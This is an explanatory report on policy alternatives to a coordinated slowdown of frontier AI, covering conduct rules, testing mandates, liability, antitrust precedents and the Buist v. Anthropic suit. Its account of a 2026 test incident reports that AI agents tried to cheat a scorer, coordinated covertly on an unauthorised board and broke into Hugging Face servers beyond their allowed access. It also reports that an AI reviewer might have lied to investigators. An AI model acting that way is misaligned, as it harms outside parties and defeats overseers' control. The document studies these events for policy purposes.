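# Independent testing, liability and conduct rules as alternatives to a joint slowdown of frontier AI

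## What are the alternatives to a joint slowdown, and why are they being debated?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The leading American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. During 2026, the heads of several of these companies said publicly that the models should improve more slowly. They said that AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, and that some had escaped the control of the people testing them. Both reasons concern catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths, collapse of critical infrastructure or loss of human control over AI systems.

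One response to the risk from frontier AI is a joint slowdown, an agreement among competing developers to limit how fast they build or release more capable models. Supporters also call it pacing or coordinated restraint, while critics call it a cartel because American antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors. Some of these critics argue that the law can manage the same risk by binding each developer separately.

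Three alternatives to a joint slowdown are conduct rules, mandatory independent evaluation and liability. A conduct rule forbids or requires a specific act, such as securing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. Mandatory independent evaluation requires a developer to let a body it does not control test its models or audit its safety practices. Liability lets people who suffer harm sue for damages. For example, if a model is good at breaking into computers, a conduct rule might require its developer to test it in a sealed environment and report any escape. Under a testing mandate, outside evaluators would check whether the model could escape. Under liability, the developer would pay the owner of any computer the model damaged.

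Conduct rules and testing apply before harm occurs, while liability applies afterward. To write a conduct rule, a legislature must work out in advance which acts are dangerous. Under liability, a court needs to establish only what went wrong in the case before it, and the developer, which understands its own systems better than any legislator, chooses the precautions. But liability relies on the threat of damages to deter developers. That threat is weaker for a developer that doubts anyone will trace the harm to it or that could never pay, and money cannot undo some harms.

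### Why a developer may take too little care

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people outside the decision. Suppose a month of extra testing would cost a developer $50 million and remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that does $100 billion of damage. The testing would prevent an expected $100 million of damage, so the developer ought to do it. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the damage, the testing is worth only $10 million to the company, which will skip it and release the model even if it is neither reckless nor misinformed.

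Competition makes testing more expensive for the developer. If customers leave for rivals during the month, it may lose $150 million instead of $50 million. Much of the extra loss is a competitor's gain, so society loses little from it, but the developer bears all of it. Even a company that expected to pay for all the harm it caused might therefore skip the test. Placing the same burden on all competitors would remove this second pressure. They could agree to it, or a law could impose it, and much of the dispute is about which to choose.

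In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of frontier developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Business Standard, in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, quoted Leo Gao of OpenAI as saying that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does best by pressing on although all would be safer if all held back.

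Some pressures also favor safety. David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, argued in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) that developers already face "massive product-liability exposure" for a damaging cyberattack and that customers punish unpredictable models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, contrasted the race to the bottom with a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. His example in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) is recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says that those companies then take an interest in the practice. Both mechanisms are plausible for dangers that a customer or a job candidate can see. They are weaker for a rare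 disaster that would mostly harm third parties, and Amodei no longer thinks they suffice.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident during a test moved the argument from theory to politics. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, programs in which a model carries out a long task without a person directing each step, and intended to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. Some of the tasks were impossible because of errors in the test, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat.

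The fullest outside account comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety research group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate through a shared piece of OpenAI's infrastructure. Over about five days, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that runs a platform for open-source AI. According to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, one agent had found exposed login credentials for the platform, and an agent later used them to run code on several of its servers. Axios identified Modal Labs as a second victim.

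Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack had more to do with learning how the automatic scorer worked than with stealing answers. The agents had already found a way to produce passing answers, but they assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built that check. The investigators also found that some agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway.

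The investigators' count of messages is fairly solid because it rests on a copy of the board itself, but their account of why the agents acted deserves more caution. It depends on some 1,300 long transcripts, and there was so much material that the investigators gave much of the reading to AI models, which are unreliable readers. One of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (Mother Jones, 2026) reported that the investigators were not confident they would have noticed if that model had lied to them. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They took no fee but accepted free use of its models, which they valued at about $400,000. OpenAI set the dates in scope and could remove non-public information, and the inquiry did not cover the company's own later investigation and remedies.

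Even on a cautious reading, the incident closely fits the externality argument, because the damage fell on a company that had no part in the test. One of the models involved was an unreleased research system, so a law that applied only once a product went on sale would not have covered it. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and promised tighter limits on internet access, better isolation and more monitoring of the models' reasoning. It also paused some training without anyone else's agreement, which Sacks's side can cite.

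None of those repairs needs a pact among competitors. *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026), in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, asked whether stopping an agent from leaving a badly configured test environment really takes a global agreement on the pace of technology. It proposed certified containment, minimal access privileges, rapid incident reporting and full civil liability for negligent releases. Amodei answered that the next swarm may be far more capable. He worried that within six to twelve months one with similar faults could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He is well placed to make that forecast but has a stake in the debate, and the July incident alone cannot confirm it. The incident did show that a leading company was already running systems with these faults.

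### The letter and the essay

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. A week later, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter's site lists 1,171 signatories, though some press counts exceed 1,200. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his company had helped to shape the wording. The signatories were worried about automated AI research. If AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same (recursive self-improvement), capabilities could grow faster than anyone can understand or control them.

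The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing such research, but they did not ask for a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Fortune (2026) that they wanted the option of slowing down later, with third-party support. Some signatories, including Gao, went further. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government got involved. The joint statement did not compare pacing tools with testing mandates or lawsuits.

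In an essay of 12 September, Amodei turned the general wish for pacing into a three-step plan. He defined pacing as companies taking enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators confirming it, not as halting training. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI was increasingly building AI, and he cited the Hugging Face incident as a second reason for pacing.

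The first is the embedded evaluator, an outside team with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff. Its members would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic immediately committed to doing this, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

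The second step is for developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Lawyers at Holland & Knight say such limits could cover the computing power used for training, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. Another possibility is a checkpoint that requires a model with a certain dangerous ability to pass certain safety checks before its developer advances it further. The third step would extend coordination to authoritarian governments, especially China.

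Step one, admitting evaluators, needs no agreement among rivals. A company can do it whatever its competitors do, and a legislature can require it of all companies without any of them talking to each other. It is therefore an alternative to a joint slowdown, even though Amodei, who proposed it, also wrote the best-known plan for one. A company can also take part of step two alone, by adopting a standard or slowing down, but it then loses ground to competitors. The limits protect each company's position only if the others keep them too. That is why Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support, and in a footnote mentioned "waivers of antitrust restrictions". Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, read this as a request for permission to discuss joint limits.

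Conduct rules and a joint slowdown overlap more than critics of the plan sometimes suggest. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, published in The American Conservative, quotes Amodei calling regulation of all American frontier companies "the most effective method of pacing". A statute could order every developer to slow down without any private pact. It would bind each company separately, as a conduct rule does, and would still limit pace, as a joint slowdown does.

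Amodei's follow-up essay in November, which proposed five principles for legislation, further mixes alternatives with slowdown measures. Risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators are alternatives in the sense used here, while speed limits on recursive self-improvement and a general pacing of the frontier are not. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him asking for regulation in addition to existing liability, "not either alone", and agrees.

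### Who wants what

Amodei and Altman want coordination with government backing. "We've talked about the need to pace it as the models get more capable," Altman said in July. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the September essay but, according to Outlook India, thought that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from public release. Withholding releases would not have addressed an incident during internal testing.

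Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, wants prosecutors and regulators to enforce existing laws and Congress to consider mandatory testing. She argues that product liability, the ordinary duty of care and consumer protection law already apply to AI companies, and that executives can be personally liable. She also suggests breaking up the largest companies. She objects that Amodei's plan would "hand the steering wheel to the very same companies and executives" who created the danger. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares her doubt about who should be in charge but agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse.

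Sacks thinks Anthropic and OpenAI should slow down on their own. "Stop pretending you need anyone else's permission," he told them. His argument depends on his premise that these two companies alone set the pace. Chinese developers' openly available models are catching up. If those developers or Google can close the gap during a pause, Anthropic and OpenAI would give up their lead and gain less time than Sacks supposes.

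Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia also favor competition and existing incentives over a coordinated slowdown. Senator Elizabeth Warren, an opponent of Huang, described him in Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) as claiming that the government should not impose meaningful regulation on his business. Both men signed the AI accord that President Trump concluded with industry leaders in September, but so did Altman, Amodei, Musk and Google's Sundar Pichai, so signing it is little evidence of anyone's position on the pace of AI development.

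That accord is voluntary and consists largely of measures such as internal and external safety audits. Trump has encouraged "self-policing", and Khan quotes him promising "tremendous self-regulation". He resists firmer rules because of competition with other countries. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said in a remark quoted in *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express.

At the opposite end of the debate from Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human-level intelligence. Most of the leading proposals in Congress are less drastic and closer to Khan's position. As of 4 December, they included federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models and mandatory incident reporting, according to the Associated Press. Democrats will control Congress from January, but at that point lawmakers had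 not decided which of these ideas a final bill should contain, or whether it should override existing state laws.

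## When is an agreement to slow AI development an illegal cartel?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890), the main American law against cartels, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts have long read it as forbidding only unreasonable restraints, because every contract restrains the people who sign it and a literal reading would outlaw most of commerce. A plaintiff must also prove an agreement between separate companies. A developer that slows down on its own does not break Section 1, even if its rivals later do the same for their own reasons.

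Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, a full inquiry into their effects. The plaintiff has to show that the agreement substantially harms competition in some market. If the defendants then show that it also benefits competition, the plaintiff can still win by showing that something less restrictive would have secured the same benefit. Such cases take years, and plaintiffs often lose them. Courts skip this inquiry for a few kinds of agreement, including those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. These are illegal per se, meaning that once the plaintiff has proved the agreement, the defendants may not argue that it was reasonable.

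Courts generally condemn agreements between rivals to limit output without considering the reasons for them, because rivals who jointly produce less can charge more, just as if they had fixed the price. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a coordinated pause is this kind of agreement, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. If a court accepted that description, it would not consider the reasons for the pause.

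An agreement to slow AI development would not necessarily limit output. If developers capped only the computing power they used for training, they would have more chips left to run existing models, and might sell more AI services than before while the models improved more slowly. This argument might keep the agreement out of the per se category, but the developers could still lose, because antitrust law protects competition in quality and innovation as well as in quantity. They could also cite *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule to a limit on televised college football games because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some things. The Court still struck the limit down under the rule of reason. AI developers would find it hard even to avoid the per se rule on this ground, because none of them needs its rivals' cooperation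 to make a chatbot.

If developers misjudge whether an agreement is legal, private plaintiffs can win treble damages, three times their actual loss. State attorneys general can sue even if the federal government has decided not to. Felstead thinks the prospect of years in court deters developers from safety work that would probably be legal.

### The engineers and the trial lawyers

Two Supreme Court decisions are closely relevant to a pause in AI development because both involved professionals who said they had restrained competition for the public good. The first, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), concerned an engineering society's ethics rule that barred members from discussing fees with a prospective client until the client had chosen an engineer. This made competitive bidding impossible. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers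 to do careless work, which could kill people.

The Court did not deny that this could happen, but held that it could not consider this kind of argument. It explained that judges applying the rule of reason assess whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, and that Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public. The society was asking the judges to find that competition itself was dangerous in one industry, which the Court called "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

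*FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) had more sympathetic defendants. About a hundred lawyers handled most of the criminal cases in Washington, D.C., against people who could not afford a lawyer. The city paid them $30 an hour for time in court and $20 for other work, which many people, including city officials, thought too little to secure a decent defense. In 1983, the lawyers agreed to take no new cases until the rates went up, and within about two weeks the city raised them to $35.

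The Court was willing to assume that the old rates had been unreasonably low and that the higher ones had produced better representation. It still held the boycott illegal per se, because the lawyers had agreed among themselves to withhold their services until the price rose, and their reasons for doing so were no defense. The lawyers also argued that the boycott was political speech aimed at persuading a government. The Court answered that they stood to gain financially and that they had restrained trade to get a law passed instead of only lobbying for it.

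Developers who agreed to hold back new models until Congress passed a safety law would be in a similar position to the lawyers. Their motive might be better, since they would presumably lose revenue during the pause, but a pause could also protect the leading developers from competition and cut their spending on chips. The Supreme Court cited both precedents as recently as 2021, in *NCAA v. Alston*, when it unanimously refused to give college sports special treatment for its social value and said that such requests should go to Congress.

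### Safety as a defense

The best reply is that if an AI system caused a disaster and governments shut the industry down, customers would lose far more than they would from a pause. On this view, a pause increases long-run output and so promotes competition in a way that the engineers' rule did not.

The argument that a pause would increase total output can work arithmetically, but it depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose a three-month pause removed a one-in-five chance of an accident after which governments would close the industry for two years. The industry would give up three months of output to save an expected 4.8 months. If the chance were one in twenty, the pause would save only 1.2 months and so reduce output overall. A court would have to choose between those probabilities based on testimony from experts who disagree. It would not count lives saved, because the argument is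 framed in terms of output to keep it within antitrust law. The engineers could have made a similar argument, since bridge collapses also harm the industry that builds bridges.

Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause that began only when a model failed a safety test, because the harms of frontier AI would fall mostly on people who are not party to any transaction. This externality argument has some force, because the usual case for competition assumes that customers will pay for quality they care about, and customers have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers. But the people who drive over a bridge did not hire its engineer either, and the Court made no exception for them. A court would have to distinguish frontier AI by the scale of the harm, and the 1978 opinion sets no threshold above which danger becomes a defense.

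Developers have a stronger defense if they restrain themselves only as far as a genuine joint project requires. Courts call such a restraint ancillary and judge it under the rule of reason. In *Aya Healthcare v. AMN Healthcare* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in California, upheld a medical staffing agency's promise not to poach employees from another agency that was sending it work. The court found that the promise was subordinate to a real collaboration and reasonably necessary to it. Two developers testing each other's unreleased models could probably promise not to release those models until the tests were over. They could hardly defend a promise to train nothing larger for a year on the same ground, because it would restrict them far more than the testing requires.

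A joint slowdown could also fail at the final stage of the rule of reason. Even if a court accepted safety as a benefit, the plaintiff could point to less restrictive ways of achieving it, such as embedded evaluators, better containment and individual pauses. The plaintiff would have to show that these could achieve much the same safety, and could cite the developers' own public commitments to some of them as evidence.

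### From sharing threat data to capping compute

An agreement's legal risk depends mainly on how free each developer remains to decide what to build and when to sell it. Sharing data about threats doesn't limit that freedom. If one company tells the others how an intruder tried to steal its model weights, they can all protect themselves and still compete as hard as before. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share federal antitrust enforcement, said jointly that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

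Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. The act's original term ran out in 2025, and the protection lasts only as long as Congress keeps renewing it. The act also fits AI imperfectly, because a report that a model deceived its testers is useful to other developers but may not describe a cyber threat. In an earlier article, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead recommended adding an express AI provision to the act or passing a separate law.

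Common test methods carry a little more antitrust risk. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public. Felstead suggests they may have set this limit because they feared regulators, though they also had ordinary commercial reasons to keep unreleased products from each other. According to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026), the law firm Vinson & Elkins considers joint safety testing lawful under the rule of reason.

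Companies can still use safety standards to shut out competitors. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code. They said plastic was a fire hazard, but they were also protecting their sales. The Supreme Court refused to shield them from antitrust liability. An AI test written by the largest companies, and too expensive for anyone else to run, would raise the same suspicion.

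A shared release threshold goes further, because a developer whose model fails the test gives up sales. Suppose the companies agree not to release a model able to design a dangerous virus until its safeguards pass a set test. If each company adopts the threshold as its own policy and may drop it at any time, the arrangement resembles an ordinary voluntary standard. If they promise one another to comply, they have agreed on when to release products.

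Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett designed the most detailed scheme of this type, and Felstead uses it to show how legal risk rises as coordination becomes more formal. A developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. Everyone resumes once the danger has been studied and reduced to an agreed level. Companies that pause voluntarily under public pressure face little legal risk because they have made no agreement. If they sign a formal pact, they risk per se illegality. In an intermediate version, each company contracts separately with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. Felstead considers this version easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work, and a court might treat the separate contracts as a single agreement among the companies.

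A cap on training compute carries the most legal risk of the four, because it applies to every model, dangerous or not, and works like a production quota. The developers could try to justify it as a rough substitute for tests that do not yet exist. A plaintiff would reply that a company with better safeguards should be free to train a larger model and win customers with it.

A credible pause needs clear commitments, notices when a model fails, verification and penalties for cheating. Felstead points out that these same features would be evidence against the members in court, because they would establish both that an agreement existed and what its terms were. A vague understanding would be harder to prosecute, but members could also break it more easily.

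### The German carmakers

A European case shows what regulators fear when rivals discuss safeguards. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Carmakers reduce them by injecting a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust. A larger tank lets a car use more of the fluid between refills, but it takes up space that buyers would rather have for luggage or a better stereo.

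Between 2009 and 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche, discussed exhaust-cleaning technology at regular meetings. They agreed on the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid and how far cars could drive between refills, and they shared figures for how much fluid their cars would use. The European Commission concluded in 2021 that each company had learned from this that the others would not try to clean exhaust better than the law required, although the technology allowed it. It fined BMW and Volkswagen about €875 million in total. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the cartel.

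The Commission reduced the fines because it had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development, without any price-fixing or division of markets. European law expressly forbids agreements that limit technical development, so the Commission did not need to treat such development as a form of output. The companies admitted their part and settled, so no court tested the theory in their case. The US Justice Department had brought a similar complaint in 1969, accusing the American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls. They also settled, but without admitting guilt.

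A joint AI slowdown would have the opposite aim. The carmakers held back a safeguard, while the AI developers say they want to hold back capabilities until safeguards catch up. Critics who equate the two ignore this difference. But an outsider would have trouble telling which kind of agreement developers had made. If they settled on a common safety standard, for example, they might also tacitly agree not to spend money on exceeding it, which would make the standard a maximum as well as a minimum.

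The Commission objected to only part of the carmakers' cooperation. It told them they could standardize the tank's filler neck, discuss quality standards for the fluid and develop dosing software together. Each of these made the safeguard easier to build and left every company free to build a better one. AI developers could apply the same test to a proposed agreement by asking whether it would require any of them to give up a safety improvement. A joint slowdown might well pass that test, but it would still restrict technical development and would need another justification. European law at least has a written exception for agreements that promote technical progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit.

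### Asking the government to impose the limit

A legislature can impose a limit on AI developers that they could not lawfully agree on among themselves. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), landlords challenged a rent-control ordinance as price-fixing. The Supreme Court rejected the challenge because the landlords charged regulated rents to comply with the city's law, not because they had agreed with one another to do so. Felstead applies this reasoning to AI. If a statute required developers to stop work when a model crossed a specified threshold, obeying it would not be a conspiracy, and the antitrust problem would largely disappear.

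The government has to make the decision itself, though. California once required wine merchants to charge the prices wine producers set, and enforced those prices without reviewing them. In a 1980 case brought by Midcal Aluminum, a wine distributor, the Supreme Court held that this arrangement did not protect the producers' price-setting from antitrust law. A law that told AI developers to negotiate their own speed limit and then enforced the result would raise a similar problem unless Congress expressly exempted the developers.

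Informal encouragement from officials gives companies even less protection. Oil companies that bought up surplus gasoline in the 1930s to support its price argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that no official could grant an immunity that Congress had not authorized. The White House accord of September 2026 should therefore give little reassurance to the companies that signed it. The Legal 500 column points out the paradox that the government invited these companies to regulate themselves, without offering them immunity, while users were suing them over alleged voluntary standards.

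Competitors who jointly lobby the government do not violate antitrust law under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, even if they want a law that would ruin their rivals. In the first of the two 1960s Supreme Court cases that gave the doctrine its name, railroads had run a deceptive publicity campaign for laws that would hurt truckers, and the Court still protected the campaign. The doctrine does not protect sham petitions, such as baseless proceedings meant only to obstruct a competitor. It also does not protect a private restraint that competitors put in place while they wait for the law, which is why it did not help the trial lawyers.

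OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could therefore work together to draft a bill capping training compute, pay for advertisements supporting it and testify for it. But they could not agree with each other to follow the cap before the bill became law.

### Buist v. Anthropic

Four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed an antitrust suit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, in federal court in San Francisco on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's company, also known as xAI) of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, and say that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial, and hope to represent paying subscribers across the country.

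The plaintiffs object to the "shortcut" of replacing individual accountability with collective restraint, but not to any company slowing down by itself, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued* (2026) reports that they also do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or a federal agency for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. Their position follows the Supreme Court's distinction between petitioning for a restraint and adopting one.

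All of the evidence in the complaint comes from executives' public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the approving replies from Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, all on the same day, as acceptances. In their words, the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They trace the coordination back to the employees' letter of July. They also argue that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a waiver. Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

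The complaint is ingenious, but its case for an agreement is weak. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behavior by competitors is not enough. Public statements can form an agreement, but these offer little to agree on, since they name no rate of progress, cap or date. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Altman wrote that "we need to pace the frontier", which is an opinion, and his one clear commitment was to admit independent evaluators, which he could do alone. The request for a waiver can also help the defendants, because a company that asks for permission may not yet have acted. The July letter was addressed to governments and looks like protected petitioning.

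The plaintiffs will also struggle to prove that they lost anything. They would have to show that the models they paid for were worse than the ones they would have had without the alleged agreement, but they sued within a week of the events that they say largely created that agreement. Some of the companies had paused work anyway after security incidents, and a company can lawfully pause on its own.

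Lehane's remark could be more damaging than the essay. During several weeks of private contact, the rivals might have discussed only sharing threat data, or they might also have discussed the pace of development. Lehane said the companies did not need a waiver to talk about safety, which suggests they discussed only threat data. If the case reaches discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, the plaintiffs could read the messages and find out.

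The reported disputes so far have been over procedure. In late October, the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempts to leave the joint case and invoke arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November, the judge had refused to let the company leave the joint case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling does not settle whether there was any agreement.

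### Exemption, guidance or neither

Developers already have two ways to reduce their legal risk. The first is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress passed in 1984 for joint research and later extended to production. It requires courts to judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. If the members notify the Justice Department and the FTC, they also face only actual damages instead of treble damages, and a winning defendant may recover its legal fees from a plaintiff who sued without good cause. A joint laboratory for testing models could qualify, but a pause could not, because the act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes amending it to allow output limits tied to specific safety triggers, provided the limits expire after a set time and are open to review.

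The second is a business review letter. Companies describe a planned collaboration to the Justice Department, which tells them whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The procedure would suit joint testing or a clearly written release standard. But a favorable letter does not bind state attorneys general, private plaintiffs or the courts, so it would not have prevented *Buist*.

Companies have lacked general guidance since December 2024, when the two agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaborations among competitors. The guidelines described "safety zones" for cooperation that was unlikely to do harm. Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the FTC and now its chairman, dissented from the withdrawal. By June 2026, the agencies had opened a public inquiry into new guidelines, and several submissions asked them to protect joint safety work by AI developers.

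Ferguson supports guidance but not exemptions. Three days after Amodei's essay, he said that when companies seek regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off". He worried that the companies wanted both barriers to new competitors and permission to cooperate behind them. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* noted that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* attributed a similar view to the administration and described the companies as seeking a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. However, Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations, which would not by itself permit an agreement on pace.

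An exemption also has critics on the other side of politics. Jonathan Kanter, who headed the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, and Alvaro Bedoya, a former FTC commissioner, say that companies need no exemption to collaborate on safety, according to the Legal 500 column. Khan, who led the FTC when it withdrew the guidelines, goes further in her objections to Amodei's plan. None of this means that a slowdown would be legal. Vinson & Elkins is comfortable with joint testing but regards the rule of reason as a fragile basis for an agreement to slow innovation.

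In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a politically mixed group of antitrust experts this question. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), its report, quotes them anonymously and gives no vote count, so it is better evidence of what the arguments are than of how widely they are held. Most of the experts opposed a formal antitrust exemption but saw value in guidance. One hoped for "prompt (!)" replies to requests for business review letters, and warned that industries have a long history of passing off anticompetitive standards as safety measures.

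Another respondent worried about how the Chamber had worded the option of relying on existing principles alone. The expert thought the wording encouraged agencies and courts to weigh safety benefits against lost competition, which the *Professional Engineers* decision arguably forbids, and that people could then ask for the same treatment for other social goals. The expert wanted guidance instead, and preferred it to an exemption because agencies can correct or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a law. A third respondent opposed any exemption, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to keep frontier AI safe, and recommended regulating them before harm occurs.

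## Which dangerous conduct can the law forbid or require directly?

A legislature can avoid the antitrust problems of a joint slowdown by writing a conduct rule instead. It has to decide whom the rule covers, what act the rule requires or forbids, how officials will learn of a breach and what the penalty will be. A mistake about any of these can make the rule useless. For example, if a law forbids careless testing but nobody outside the company can see the tests, even a huge fine will deter little.

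California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) was the first American state law aimed at frontier developers. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act sets special duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models. In Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offering them had earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

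Computing power and revenue are easy to check but are only rough signs of danger. A more efficient training method could produce a dangerous model that falls below every threshold. SB 53 states that smaller developers may one day pose catastrophic risks, and it requires a state department to recommend new definitions each year, which the legislature would still have to adopt. H.R. 9917 would let the Department of Homeland Security revise the bill's definitions annually by regulation, which is faster.

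### Methods and results

A legislature that wants to stop agents from escaping during tests could prescribe a method, such as disconnecting every test machine from the internet. An inspector could check compliance in an afternoon. But in July OpenAI's agents communicated through the company's own infrastructure, which a rule about internet connections might not have mentioned. More capable agents will find other routes, so a developer could obey the law and still lose control of its agents. A developer that invented a safer method might also have to wait for the law to be amended before using it.

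The legislature could instead prescribe a result: no agent under test may gain access to anyone else's computer. This rule would not become outdated, because developers would have to change their precautions whenever their models improved. But compliance is hard to check before something goes wrong. If 30,000 independent test runs produce no escape, there is about 95 percent confidence that the true escape rate is below one in 10,000 (the usual approximation for this upper limit is three divided by the number of runs). Even at that rate, a test as large as OpenAI's in July could produce several escapes. The estimate also holds only if monitors notice every escape and the next model behaves like the last one.

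New York's legislature tried a result-based rule. According to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*, the bill that first passed would have barred developers from deploying models that could cause "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $30 million. The amended law contains no such ban. According to the law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King, the governor also pressed for much lower penalties. The ban would have been hard to enforce because regulators would have had to decide how much risk was unreasonable before any harm had occurred and without an agreed way to measure it.

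### Holding developers to their own plans

SB 53 and the final RAISE Act leave the choice between methods and results to each developer. A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a set of procedures for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The company also may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following the framework.

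This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. If a developer commits in its framework to assessing a model before using it widely inside the company, and then skips the assessment, the state can fine the developer. The procedures can also change with the technology without a new statute.
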